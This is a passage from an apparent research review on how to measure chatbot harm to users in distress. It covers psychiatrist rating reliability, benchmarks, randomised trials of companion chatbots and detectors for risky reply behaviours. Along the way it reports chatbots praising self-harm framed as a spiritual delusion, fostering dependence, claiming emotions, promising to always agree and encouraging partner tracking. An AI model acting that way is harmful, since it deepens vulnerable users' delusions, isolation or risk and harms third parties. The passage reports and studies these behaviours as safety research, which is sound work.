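The term $\sigma^2_{\text{rater}}$ is the variance due to some raters being stricter than others. The term $\sigma^2_{\text{error}}$ is the remaining variance, including rating mistakes and disagreements about particular replies. By a common rule of thumb, an ICC below .40 is poor and one of at least .75 is excellent.

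| Scale | ICC for one psychiatrist | ICC for the average of three | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries | .087 | .223 | −.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | .161 | .366 | −.014 |
| Severity of harm | .186 | .406 | −.001 |
| Correctness | .204 | .434 | .067 |
| Empathy | .204 | .435 | −.024 |
| Relevance | .256 | .507 | .062 |
| Practical advice | .274 | .532 | .131 |
| Active listening | .295 | .556 | .209 |

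These ICCs are low, but an ICC also depends on how much the replies differ. The psychiatrists' average ratings for severity of harm were 3.9, 4.3 and 4.7 out of 5, so they considered most of the replies fairly safe. When replies are nearly equally safe, even small disagreements make up most of the variance. The same psychiatrists would probably have reached a higher ICC if the researchers had included some clearly dangerous replies.

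Krippendorff's alpha compares how much raters disagree about the same reply ($D_o$) with how much any two ratings picked at random would differ ($D_e$):

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It can also be negative. Suppose one rater gives every reply a 2 and another gives every reply a 4. Their ratings of the same reply always differ by 2 points, so with squared differences $D_o$ is 4. But two ratings picked at random from all the ratings differ only about half the time, so $D_e$ is about 2 and alpha is about −1.

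Similarly, on the boundaries scale, Psychiatrist C gave 92% of the replies a 2, while Psychiatrist A's ratings ranged from 3 to 5. The negative alpha therefore doesn't show that they ranked the replies in opposite orders. If the same psychiatrists rate every model, a constant difference in strictness doesn't affect which model scores higher. But a psychiatrist who gives almost every reply the same rating doesn't help much in choosing between models.

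Jafari and colleagues also calculated how far a reply's three ratings typically were from their average. For ratings of 4, 4 and 5, this distance is 0.44 points. It was 0.60 points for replies to users with suicidal thoughts or hallucinations, 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for ADHD. The difference between suicidal thoughts and ADHD is modest but statistically significant. Seven of the ten replies with the most disagreement concerned suicide or self-harm, which are among the subjects where a mistake would matter most.

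### What the interviews showed

After the ratings, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes. Psychiatrist A looked first for anything that could hurt someone and accepted most replies that avoided it. Psychiatrist B cared most about empathy and practical steps, because a safe but cold reply could make someone close the chat and not try again. Psychiatrist C emphasised the user's culture, and gave high marks for boundaries only if the reply stated that it came from an AI and not a professional. Psychiatrist A was satisfied with the boundaries if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

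Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists disagreed because they had different but reasonable clinical philosophies, and that averaging their ratings produces a standard none of them holds. The interviews make this plausible, but people can find good reasons for their ratings afterwards. Each psychiatrist also rated each reply only once, so we can't tell how consistent each psychiatrist's own ratings were.

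The rubric probably caused some of the disagreement too. A 2 for boundaries meant that a reply had no disclaimer and overstepped into diagnosis or treatment, while a 4 required a clear statement of the model's role. A reply that recommended a doctor but had no disclaimer fits neither description, so A and C could both defend their ratings. Asking about disclaimers and overstepping separately might have helped, though perhaps not much, because the clinicians in DistressBench also agreed poorly about disclaimers (a kappa of .27) on a yes-or-no question.

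In the researchers' rubric, a 5 on either harm scale means no harm. C gave the highest ratings on both scales, so C seems to have seen the least potential harm in the replies, unless C misread the scales. The researchers instead argue that these ratings show C saw the most.

The most important comment for forecasting came from Psychiatrist B, who said that raters have to imagine who will receive a reply and may imagine different people. If A pictures a resilient adult and C pictures an isolated teenager, their ratings could differ and both be right. Some of the apparent disagreement about a reply may therefore reflect differences in how it would affect different people.

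A larger panel would make the average rating more reproducible. Based on the ICCs, the average would reach a reliability of .75 with about 8 psychiatrists for active listening and about 32 for boundaries. Even then, it could be a poor forecast of how both the adult and the teenager would react.

### Agreement and predictive validity

A score is reliable if raters agree on it, and it has predictive validity if it forecasts the outcome it is meant to represent. Raters agree much more readily on what a reply contains than on how good it is. In *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators rated chatbots' replies to simulated users in distress. Their agreement (alpha) was .88 on whether a reply directed the user to professional or social support, but .40 on how far it validated the user's emotions and .27 on how far it dismissed them. In DistressBench, clinicians'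 agreement (kappa) was .64 on whether a reply met specific criteria, but only about .05 on how safe it was and whether they would send it.

A benchmark's designers can therefore improve reliability by asking graders narrow questions about the text. This is sensible, but it leaves whoever wrote the criteria to predict how a reply will affect the user. If a clinician wrongly expects a crisis line to help a particular user, graders can all agree that the reply includes one and still miss the mistake.

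Rein and colleagues checked whether their scores matched clinicians' overall judgement and found only a weak link. Replies that a clinician would have sent met 66.5% of the criteria on average, compared with 58.2% for the others. If we pick one reply of each kind at random, the one the clinician would have sent scores higher about 63% of the time. The same clinician made both judgements, which probably strengthens the link. The researchers don't claim that the scores correlate with harm to real users.

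Raters can also share an error. Writers of gratitude letters and outside readers both underestimated the recipients' mood. Experts judging empathic replies agreed with each other but hardly at all with the recipients. In both cases, a second rater from the same group would have repeated the first one's mistake.

Model judges can share errors too. In *Whose Assessment of Distress?*, Aquilina, Li and Lin (2026) had people and models judge how distressed Reddit posters were. When members of the poster's own community saw no distress or only mild distress, the open-weight models were right 31% to 44% of the time and mostly guessed too high. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also guessed too high on these posts, though Claude Opus 4 was more cautious. Human outsiders guessed too high about as often as too low. A panel of three models that overestimate mild distress could agree almost perfectly and still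 be wrong. The study concerned posters' distress, so it doesn't show that models make the same error about readers' reactions.

In SIM-VAIL, two model judges' overall risk scores for whole conversations correlated at .91, while the main judge's ratings of single exchanges correlated at only .49 with a clinician's. The second figure is lower partly because a single clinician's ratings are noisy. Two clinicians' ratings correlated at .41, so even a judge whose ratings matched the clinicians' shared opinion exactly would correlate at only about .64 (the square root of .41) with one of them. The judge's .49 is about three quarters of that, which suggests it predicts the shared opinion quite well. A judge can therefore agree with clinicians more than they agree with each other without being a better clinician. But the .49 measures only agreement with clinicians, whose shared opinion could still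 be a poor forecast of the emotional impact on users.

Low reliability limits how well ratings can predict harm. With an ICC of .186 for severity, the ratings of individual psychiatrists like these three can correlate with real harm at no more than about .43 on average. The true limit is slightly higher because differences in strictness also lower the ICC. One psychiatrist could still do much better than average if their approach happened to be right, but there is no way to identify that person from the ratings alone.

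The experts' forecasts may also be inaccurate. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians' judgements of suicide risk were only slightly better than chance. Raters of chatbot replies have much less information than those clinicians had about their patients.

### Distress and harm

Suppose a user feels so well that she wants to stop taking her medication. A reply that explains the risk of relapse may worry her but keep her well, while one that congratulates her on her progress may please her but lead to her being hospitalized. The congratulatory reply scores better if raters judge expected distress, but worse if they judge harm. Similarly, Psychiatrist A said that telling someone she is doing fine may feel supportive now but delay her treatment for years.

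Weilnhammer and colleagues designed SIM-VAIL to find this kind of harm. They argue that a chatbot can make a problem worse by repeatedly being supportive in the wrong way. If a user fears abandonment, warm replies every evening could deepen her dependence on the chatbot. If a user is prone to psychosis, a sympathetic reply could reinforce her belief that strangers are sending her messages. Concern scores from the judge model generally rose as conversations went on, and were lower for psychologically healthy simulated users with the same goals. These results fit the argument, although they show only how a model judged simulated conversations.

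Aquilina and colleagues give a more extreme example in *Lost in Delusion*. Llama-3.1-8B identified the risk and offered help when a simulated user mentioned self-harm, but praised the same behaviour as meaningful when the user described it as part of a spiritual delusion. That praise might well have made a real user feel understood.

Distress still matters for its own sake, and it can be a small harm. On the severity scale that Jafari and colleagues used, mild discomfort is a minor problem and significant discomfort is limited harm. But raters had to use the same scale for discomfort and death, so a severity rating isn't a good way to estimate distress. People's general idea of harm also seems to lean towards physical danger. After adjusting for requests' other features, *PluriHarms* found that requests involving self-harm or harm to children got higher ratings, while those involving psychological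 harm got somewhat lower ones.

This affects how researchers should test a score. If they compared SIM-VAIL's scores with how users felt just after reading, some of the worst-scoring replies might be among the most comforting. That wouldn't refute the scores, because they don't measure immediate feelings. Likewise, the impact bias in people's forecasts of feelings doesn't mean that they overestimate the danger of a wrong dose.

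### When expert judgement is enough

The best argument for relying on judgement is that researchers can't test the worst harms on people. No ethics committee would let them randomly assign suicidal users to receive a reply that encourages suicide. Weilnhammer and colleagues defend their simulations partly by arguing that some of these tests would be unethical or infeasible with real users. Rare harms are also hard to measure. If a reply raised the risk of self-harm in the following week from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, researchers would need about 23,500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it.

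Some replies are also wrong however the user feels about them. A chatbot shouldn't tell a suicidal person what dose would be lethal, even if she thanks it and never uses the information. An empty reply can be just as clear a failure. In DistressBench, Claude Fable 5 returned an empty reply in 7.5% of attempts. This happened in 34% of the conversations with an escalating, agitated user but in less than 1% of those about planning suicide. A filter somewhere between the model and the researchers probably caused the empty replies. A benchmark that rewards refusals would count them as safe, which is clearly a mistake even without a survey of users.

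Experts' judgements also draw on past outcomes. Psychiatrists have treated patients and read trials, and guidelines summarise what many of them have learned. For example, the advice to acknowledge a deluded person's distress without endorsing the delusion comes from clinical practice. But clinicians gain this experience by treating people face to face over months, and they seldom learn how a single sentence affected a patient. They are therefore better at spotting gross errors than at judging which of two decent replies is better.

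These arguments support using judged scores to block replies that break a clear rule, to find failures that a person should examine, and to check whether a new version of a model has stopped doing something important, such as naming a crisis line. They also support caution when experts disagree. Jafari and colleagues would keep expert evaluation but recommend publishing how well the experts agreed, recording each expert's approach, and sending disputed replies for human review.

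The arguments don't support treating a score as a measured effect. A model that scores 85% on DistressBench met more of the clinicians' criteria than one that scores 75%, but it may not upset fewer users or prevent more suicides. Weilnhammer and colleagues say that their scores describe how chatbots behave in simulations and don't predict what will happen to individual users. The ethical objection to testing severe harms also doesn't apply to ordinary distress. Researchers can safely ask adults how they feel after reading a slightly clumsy reply about an unanswered message, so developers have little reason to rely on a judge alone to decide which of two such replies is gentler.

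## What users report when their reactions are measured

People usually feel a little better right after talking to a friendly chatbot, but randomised trials have found little average change in their well-being weeks later. Most of these trials compare one kind of chatbot conversation with another, so if one group ends up worse off, its members may have benefited less rather than been harmed.

### Right after a conversation

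The best evidence for an immediate benefit concerns loneliness. De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, randomly assigned 1,381 adults to chat for 15 minutes with one of three chatbots based on GPT-4: a caring companion, an impersonal assistant, or a restricted chatbot that would help only with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. On a 100-point scale, loneliness fell by 8.7 points with the companion and 2.1 points with the assistant. It hardly changed with the restricted chatbot, so the passing of time and the repeated questions can't explain the falls. A further experiment with 713 people measured loneliness only after the chat. Loneliness averaged 25.6 among people who had talked to the companion and 36.9 among those who had talked to the restricted chatbot.

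A chatbot that refuses most requests is a weak comparison. In a smaller experiment, loneliness fell by 6.8 points after 15 minutes with a chatbot, 7.1 after talking to another participant and 3.1 after watching YouTube. It rose by 4.9 points among people who did nothing. De Freitas and colleagues emphasise that the fall after YouTube wasn't statistically significant. But only 54 people used the chatbot and 37 watched YouTube, so chance could easily explain the 3.7-point difference between the two groups.

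The relief also seems to fade quickly. In another experiment, 314 people talked to the companion every day for a week, and 362 others only reported how lonely they were. Loneliness fell from an average of 36.6 before a chat to 30.7 after it. People who didn't chat averaged roughly 36 over the week, so those who did were apparently about as lonely as the others when they began the next day's chat.

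A chatbot's manner affects how people feel after using it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal activity of a Llama model to produce five versions, ranging from cold, formal and relationship-avoiding to very warm and relationship-seeking. They randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. After conversations about personal matters, mood was 2.5 points higher on a 100-point scale with the relationship-seeking versions than with the relationship-avoiding versions, after adjusting for mood beforehand. People also rated the relationship-seeking versions as more engaging, by 11 points in the first session but only 4 in the twentieth. A developer who collects ratings after a single conversation would therefore overestimate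 how engaging users will find this manner over a month.

Users' expectations also affect their reactions. In two experiments by Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, people recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather tell an AI or a human stranger about it. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a five-minute text chat with one or the other. The final sample was 944 people, about two thirds of whom had asked for the AI. Within that group, people who got the AI found their partner more empathic, and the chat more enjoyable and satisfying, than people who got a human. Among people who had asked for a human, ratings were mostly similar whichever partner they got.

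Shi and colleagues randomised which partner people got, not whether they could choose, so their study doesn't establish that choosing an AI makes its support feel better. People who asked for the AI already thought it much less judgmental than a human, and they might have liked it just as much without being offered a choice. A model judge rated the AI's messages as equally empathic whether or not the user had asked for it, so the difference in how the support felt probably came from the users.

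### Forecasts compared with reported feelings

De Freitas and colleagues also tested whether people can predict the relief a chatbot gives. In the smaller experiment, participants predicted how lonely and disconnected they would feel after their assigned activity, then rated the same feelings afterwards. Lower ratings mean less loneliness.

| Activity | People | Predicted | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
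| AI chatbot | 54 | 43.6 | 34.5 |
| YouTube | 37 | 45.1 | 36.8 |
| Another participant | 46 | 36.3 | 32.9 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 61.2 | 63.7 |

People underestimated the chatbot's benefit by 9 points. De Freitas and colleagues suggest this may be because people don't know AI companions well or hold stereotypes about them. But people also underestimated YouTube's benefit by 8 points, and they presumably knew what watching it was like. About half of the original 601 participants failed a question about what the researchers had asked them, but the results were similar with those people included.

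The evidence from the week-long experiment is weaker. A separate group of 246 people imagined talking to the companion every day and predicted that each chat would reduce their loneliness by 4.4 points, while actual users reported a reduction of 5.9 points. The difference was significant when the researchers pooled all the answers as if each came from a different person (p = .003), but not when they accounted for repeated answers from the same person (p = .17).

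In Shi and colleagues' experiments, people also received more emotional support from the AI than they had expected, with a large effect size of 0.91. People who asked for a human and got one received less support than they had expected (effect size 0.38).

Like the writers of gratitude letters, people who talked to the AI underestimated the benefit, which is the opposite of an impact bias. But they were predicting their reaction to a whole conversation, so the results don't show how well anyone could predict the effect of a single reply, or who would benefit most.

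### Well-being weeks later

The relationship-seeking versions gave people a small boost in mood after each conversation, but after a month they had made no detectable difference to people's well-being. Kirk and colleagues combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and well-being into one score for emotional health and one for social health. The relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding groups differed by 0.00 standard deviations in emotional health, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05, which rules out all but a very small average effect.

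The topic of conversation did make a small difference. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned half of the participants to talk about personal matters and the other half to debate UK politics. After a month, the first group's emotional health was 0.06 standard deviations worse than the second group's. To find out whether talking about personal matters was harmful, the researchers compared both groups with 1,506 other people who had talked to the AI only once, a month earlier. Emotional health was 0.09 standard deviations better in the politics group than in this comparison group, and about the same in the group that discussed personal matters.

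Kirk and colleagues conclude that emotional conversations may be a missed opportunity rather than a direct harm. That is plausible, but they did not randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of them. If everyone in the month-long study would have improved by 0.09 standard deviations anyway, perhaps because they enjoyed taking part, a month of emotional conversations left people slightly worse off than they would otherwise have been.

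In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 UK adults talk to GPT-4o once for 20 minutes. Most received advice on their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen group talked about hobbies. Right afterwards, well-being was 0.09 points lower in the advice group than in the hobby group, on a score that combined ten questionnaires. The researchers describe this as a temporary reduction in well-being, but they also report that the conversations briefly improved well-being whatever the topic. Advice therefore seems to have helped less than talking about hobbies, rather than making people feel worse than before.

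Two to three weeks later, the difference shrank to 0.02 points and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Yet 76% of the advice group said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 60% of the hobby group. A conversation can therefore change what people do, or at least what they say they did, without a lasting effect on how they feel.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) analysed 981 people who used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. Loneliness fell slightly, but so did contact with other people. Since everybody used a chatbot, the researchers can't tell whether it caused either change, and they mention holidays and the time of year as other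 possible causes.

The differences between the randomised groups were tiny. On a scale from 1 to 4, people assigned personal topics were 0.03 points lonelier at the end than people who chose their own topics, but also slightly less dependent on the chatbot. People who used either voice were 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely than people who typed. Fang and colleagues report these differences as significant. However, a rough calculation from the initial spread in loneliness scores gives a standard error of 0.02 to 0.03 points for comparing two groups of this size. The differences could therefore well be due to chance.

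Comparing chatbot use with a different activity comes closer to testing what parents and regulators worry about. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to either talk to the companion chatbot Replika or play word games for at least 10 minutes a day for three weeks. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or relationships. However, a study of this size can reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.45 standard deviations, many times larger than the effects in the bigger trials.

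*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from a trial of Flourish, an app designed to improve well-being. The app's chatbot suggests activities such as keeping a journal or paying a friend a compliment. Researchers randomly gave some of 486 US students access to it for six weeks. By the end, students with the app reported more positive feelings than students without it (an effect size of 0.33). They also did slightly better on loneliness, belonging, resilience, mindfulness and flourishing. The app had no significant effect on negative feelings, depression, anxiety or stress.

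These gains may come from the app's design, but the comparison was also easier because the other students got nothing new to do. The app's measured effect therefore includes any benefit of having a new routine or expecting to feel better. The p-values for the six main benefits all fell between .02 and .05, which is less convincing than a few much lower values would be. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish and another holds shares in it.

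| Trial | Comparison | Measured after | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Relationship-seeking or relationship-avoiding AI | 4 weeks of use | None in emotional health |
| Kirk and colleagues | Personal matters or politics | 4 weeks of use | Emotional health 0.06 SD worse |
| Luettgau and colleagues | Personal advice or hobbies | 2 to 3 weeks after one chat | None in well-being |
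| Fang and colleagues | Personal or freely chosen topics | 4 weeks of use | Loneliness 0.03 points higher (scale 1 to 4) |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika or word games | 3 weeks of use | No significant difference in loneliness |
| Cachia and colleagues | Flourish or no app | 6 weeks of access | Positive feelings 0.33 SD higher |

### Wanting to come back

People can grow attached to a chatbot without becoming happier or less happy. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who used a relationship-seeking version scored 6 points higher on a 100-point scale for sadness when each week's conversations ended, and 6 points higher for inclination to seek AI companionship in future. Moderately warm versions had the strongest effects, while the warmest seem to have put some people off.

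Kirk and colleagues also tracked how each person's feelings changed over the month. About 23% came to enjoy the chatbot less but felt sadder when the week's conversations ended, which the researchers call a sign of dependency forming. About a quarter of people would fit this description if both trends were random and unrelated, so the 23% means little on its own. The comparison between randomised groups is more informative. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more showed this pattern. The pattern is not enough to diagnose dependency, but it is a reason to follow such users for longer than a month.

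Shi and colleagues reanalysed the four-week ChatGPT trial, which several of them had worked on. Over the trial, the share of the 981 participants who said they would choose an AI to talk to about personal issues rose from 25% to 32%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82% to 77%. The preference for AI rose by 12 percentage points among people assigned personal topics and by 9.5 points among those who chose their own, but did not rise among people assigned impersonal topics. Because these groups were assigned at random, personal conversations probably caused much of the shift. The researchers didn't track whom people actually confided in, so we don't know whether anyone talked to their friends less.

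Four weeks after the Replika trial ended, only 22% of those who answered a follow-up survey had kept using Replika at all, compared with 62% who had kept playing the word games. Replika may appeal less to people assigned to use it than to people who seek it out.

### Why heavy users may be lonelier

The most worrying result from the four-week ChatGPT trial is that people who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier, saw other people less and depended on the chatbot more. But Fang and colleagues didn't randomise the amount of use. Participants had to talk to the chatbot for five minutes a day and could continue as long as they liked.

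Heavy use could have made people lonelier, or lonely people could have talked to the chatbot for longer. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which helps but doesn't account for later events. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and used the chatbot more, even if it was helping her.

A survey of Character.AI users, who talk to chatbots that play characters, would be even harder to interpret if it measured each person only once. If people who use the chatbots for company had lower well-being than people who use them for fun, the chatbots might be making the first group unhappy, or unhappy people might be looking for company. A larger survey would measure the difference more precisely, but it wouldn't show which explanation is right.

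The same problem can make a chatbot look helpful. In the study by Luettgau and colleagues, people who followed the chatbot's advice on personal problems later had better well-being than people who ignored it. But the gap was at least as large for advice about hobbies. Perhaps any advice helps, or perhaps people who feel able to change something in their lives are more likely both to act on advice and to improve.

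### Tests of vulnerable users

Guingrich and Graziano planned in advance to test whether vulnerable people are more affected by a companion chatbot. They divided the Replika users into 31 more vulnerable and 47 less vulnerable people, based on mental health conditions, loneliness, self-esteem, neuroticism and social health. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how much they thought the chatbot had affected their social lives. With so few people, the test could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.65 standard deviations or more. It also relied on users' judgement of the chatbot's impact, and someone who is becoming isolated may not notice.

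Fang and colleagues had far more participants, but their analyses of user differences were exploratory. They searched many characteristics for patterns, so some of the patterns they found may be due to chance. People with a stronger tendency to become attached to others ended the month lonelier, and people who had used companion chatbots before ended it more dependent on ChatGPT. Both groups might have changed in these ways without the trial. People who trusted the chatbot more were also more dependent on it, but the researchers measured trust only at the end, by which time dependence could have increased it.

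Cachia and colleagues found no reliable sign that the benefits of Flourish depended on students' background or initial mental health. But 486 students were barely enough to detect the average effects, so this is weak evidence that the app works equally well for everyone.

Luettgau and colleagues instead counted how many people got worse. Depending on the condition, about 6% to 8% showed a clear increase in symptoms of depression or anxiety, or crossed the threshold that suggests a clinical problem. The rates were about the same among people who had only talked about their hobbies, so most of the people who got worse would probably have done so anyway.

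This comparison is less sensitive than the total of 2,302 participants suggests. If the researchers divided people evenly among their nine conditions, only about 250 talked about hobbies. The study would then have had an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 7% to about 12%, but would probably have missed a rise to 9%, which would matter a great deal for a product with millions of users.

### What the trials could miss

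Nearly all these results rely on self-reports. Participants knew they were using a chatbot and could often guess what the researchers hoped to find, which may have led some to exaggerate the benefits. Kirk and colleagues also tested behaviour by letting people spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI at the end. About 44% did, and they had reported being much sadder about the conversations ending (66 out of 100, compared with 36 for the others). This suggests that the reports of attachment were at least partly accurate, although people also say goodbye out of politeness.

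Dropout is a bigger problem in some trials than in others. Kirk and colleagues kept 91% of the people who started talking to the AI. Fang and colleagues enrolled 2,539 people but analysed only 981, and the most common reason for exclusion was missing too many daily conversations. Anyone who stopped because the chatbot upset them would be among those excluded. In the week-long loneliness experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, 23% of people who had to chat dropped out, compared with 14% of those who only answered questions. The results were similar when the researchers included the people who had left early.

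The trials also tested much lighter use than in the cases that have caused the most concern. Participants in the four-week ChatGPT trial averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes. Luettgau and colleagues used a filter to replace harmful advice before anyone could read it. They estimate that 22 of the 2,302 participants would otherwise have received at least one potentially harmful message. Such precautions are right for an experiment, but they mean the results don't apply to someone in crisis who talks for hours to a chatbot without such a filter.

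Even a trial with realistic use could easily miss a rare harm. Suppose that a chatbot causes a severe crisis in 1 of every 1,000 users. The probability that a study of 1,000 users includes no such case is

$$(1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

or 37%. Researchers would need about 3,000 users for a 95% chance of seeing even one case. One case wouldn't show that the chatbot was responsible, because some people have a crisis in any given month without using one. As the earlier example of a doubled risk of self-harm showed, it would take tens of thousands of people to separate the two.

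Average well-being wouldn't reveal the harm either. If 1 user in 1,000 got worse by three standard deviations, an enormous change, the average would fall by only 0.003 standard deviations. The most precise estimate in these trials, from Kirk and colleagues, has a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations. A trial like these could find no effect on well-being even if the chatbot would cause a crisis for 10,000 out of 10 million users, so an average effect of zero doesn't rule out rare, severe harm.

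## How predicted harm can be checked against measured harm

Developers can correct a model's forecasts of distress by asking a small random sample of users how they feel. This corrects the average forecast but can make forecasts for vulnerable users worse. It also doesn't help with harms that are too rare or too severe to measure in such a sample. Because forecasts can differ from outcomes, some researchers limit their claims to what a chatbot does, while others want to find out much more about what happens to users.

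### Detecting behaviour without calling it harm

Akpinar, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) took the first approach in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*. They argue that chat logs can't show whether a user was harmed, because harm depends on the user's circumstances and may take many conversations to develop. They therefore built detectors for eight behaviours that could plausibly lead to harm and that a rater can recognise in a single reply. Four are claims the chatbot makes about itself, such as that it has emotions. The other four concern other people or the chatbot's relationship with the user, such as a promise always to agree with the user.

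To get training data, they had GPT-5.4.2 write prompts designed to provoke each behaviour and collected 47,062 replies, mostly from three other models. GPT-5.4.2 then judged three times whether each reply showed each behaviour, and the majority judgment became the label. DeepSeek's model judged the privacy cases because GPT-5.4.2 was unreliable on them. This produced 373,873 labels, only 2.7% of them positive. One person labelled 2,959 of the same cases and agreed with the models on 92.4%.

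The best detector works in two stages. A simple statistical model first picks out replies that might show a behaviour, with a threshold low enough to catch at least 90% of true cases in the development data. The model judge then examines only those replies, and the detector flags a reply if the judge also finds the behaviour. On held-out human labels, precision (the share of flags that were correct) was 0.86 and recall (the share of true cases found) was 0.76, averaged over the eight behaviours. Running the judge on every reply gave a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.78, and took almost four times as many calls to the judge.

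All the detectors were weakest on claimed emotions, with F1 scores between .53 and .58. The definition excludes polite phrases such as "happy to help" but includes saying one feels sad about the user's news, and many replies probably fall in between. With only one annotator, we can't tell whether two people would agree on those replies.

Precision also depends on how common a behaviour is. The researchers deliberately included many positive test cases. If 30% were positive, a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.76 would mean that the detector wrongly flags about 5% of replies without the behaviour. If only 1% of real replies showed the behaviour, about 13% of the same detector's flags would be correct. That figure is probably too low, because ordinary replies should be easier to classify than replies to prompts designed to provoke the behaviour. When Akpinar and colleagues checked flags on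 real conversations with the companion chatbot Replika, about 76% were correct.

The researchers also ran the detectors on 10,066 replies from WildChat, a large collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. They report that the two-stage detector flagged 1.5% of replies and the judge alone flagged 0.4%. But the two-stage detector can only flag a reply if the judge agrees, so they may have swapped these figures. They didn't estimate precision or recall on this sample.

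In conversations with people who showed signs of delusional thinking, flagged replies came in clusters. After a reply that encouraged attachment, the next reply was about seven times as likely as an average reply to do the same. Akpinar and colleagues see this as support for monitoring whole conversations. But the clustering doesn't show that the behaviour escalates, because the same pattern would appear if some conversations contained more of the behaviour throughout.

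### Linking a behaviour to an outcome

Akpinar and colleagues say that a flag is not evidence that anyone was harmed. A developer can still use their detectors to check whether a new version of a chatbot asks lonely users to stay more often than the old one did, without predicting how anyone will feel. But the choice of these eight behaviours rests on a prediction that they matter, and it is not known how well the flags predict harm. Researchers could measure at least one outcome for each behaviour.

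| Behaviour | Example | Outcome to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming consciousness | Wanting to keep existing | Belief that the chatbot is conscious |
| Claiming human experience | Memories of a childhood | Misplaced trust in its personal advice |
| Claiming a body | Sitting next to the user | Confusion about what is real |
| Claiming emotions | Missing the user | Guilt about ending a conversation |
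| Reinforcing attachment | Asking her to stay for the chatbot's sake | Lost sleep and failed attempts to cut down |
| Replacing people | Being better than her friends | Time spent with friends and family |
| Promising to agree | Never questioning her decisions | Willingness to consider other evidence |
| Encouraging privacy violations | Tracking a partner's phone | Harm to the partner |

In the last row, the person harmed isn't in the conversation, so even a perfect measure of the user's feelings would miss it.

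A correlation between flags and outcomes wouldn't show that the behaviour caused harm, because lonely users may be more likely to ask whether the chatbot misses them. To find out whether removing the behaviour would help, researchers need to randomly assign people to versions of a chatbot that differ only in that behaviour and follow them for weeks.

The trial by Kirk and colleagues comes closest for attachment, but its relationship-seeking model versions also differed in general warmth, so it doesn't isolate the effect of asking a user to stay.

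### Following the person as well as the transcript

In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026) criticise most safety tests for grading a single reply or the end of a short script, when harmful conversations can run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. A test that grades only the last message can't show when the chatbot first approved of a user's false belief, or whether it later challenged that belief. They want researchers to analyse whole dialogues turn by turn and to check short tests against much longer conversations.

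Second, they argue that nobody can reliably read a person's mental state from a transcript. A calm user and an agitated one can write similar messages. The psychiatrists among them add that some of their highest-risk patients say the least, while other patients whose thoughts are very hard to follow pose no danger. This is a problem for any detector that uses only text, however accurate its labels are.

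Morrin and colleagues propose asking people after a short conversation how certain they are of their belief, whether they would consider evidence against it, how activated they feel and how much they want to continue the conversation. Researchers would also find out how they slept that night and what they did next. For severe outcomes, clinicians would report suspected cases and invite patients to donate their transcripts. With consent, researchers would link the transcripts to health records of hospital admissions, medication changes and self-harm.

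These proposals would test assumptions that now go unchecked. For example, many chatbots end a conversation abruptly when a user mentions suicide. Morrin and colleagues compare this to a therapist walking out of the room, and cite research linking imposed endings of therapy to worse outcomes. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove any particular chatbot rule is harmful. Following up with users would help to show whether ending the conversation abruptly protects them or leaves them worse off.

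The costs are considerable:

- **Consent.** Someone in a crisis may not be able to give informed consent, so researchers may have to wait until she recovers. Her transcripts may also describe friends and relatives who never agreed to take part.
- **Privacy.** A chat log linked to a health record can identify someone even without her name. Morrin and colleagues recommend collecting as little data as possible, storing identities separately and restricting access to secure research environments.
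- **Time.** Measuring outcomes takes weeks or months, and developers may replace the model before the results are ready.

Donated transcripts also have a selection problem. SPIRALS, a Stanford project, asks people who have had harmful experiences with chatbots to describe them and, if they wish, share their conversations. This is a good way to learn how conversations go wrong, but not how often, because people with uneventful conversations have no reason to take part.

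### Correcting many forecasts with a few measurements

For ordinary distress, a developer can combine cheap forecasts with a small number of measurements. Suppose a model forecasts users' distress after 10,000 replies, and the average forecast is 1.2 points. The developer then asks a random sample of 100 of these users how they feel. The average forecast for this sample is 1.1, but the users report only 0.3, so the model overpredicted by 0.8. Subtracting this error from the overall average gives

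$$1.2 - (1.1 - 0.3) = 0.4$$

The sampled replies happened to have slightly lower forecasts than the full set (1.1 against 1.2). If the forecasts are any good, these replies were also slightly less upsetting than average, so the estimate for the full set should be higher than the measured 0.3.

The correction works without assuming that the forecasts are accurate, but it has conditions:

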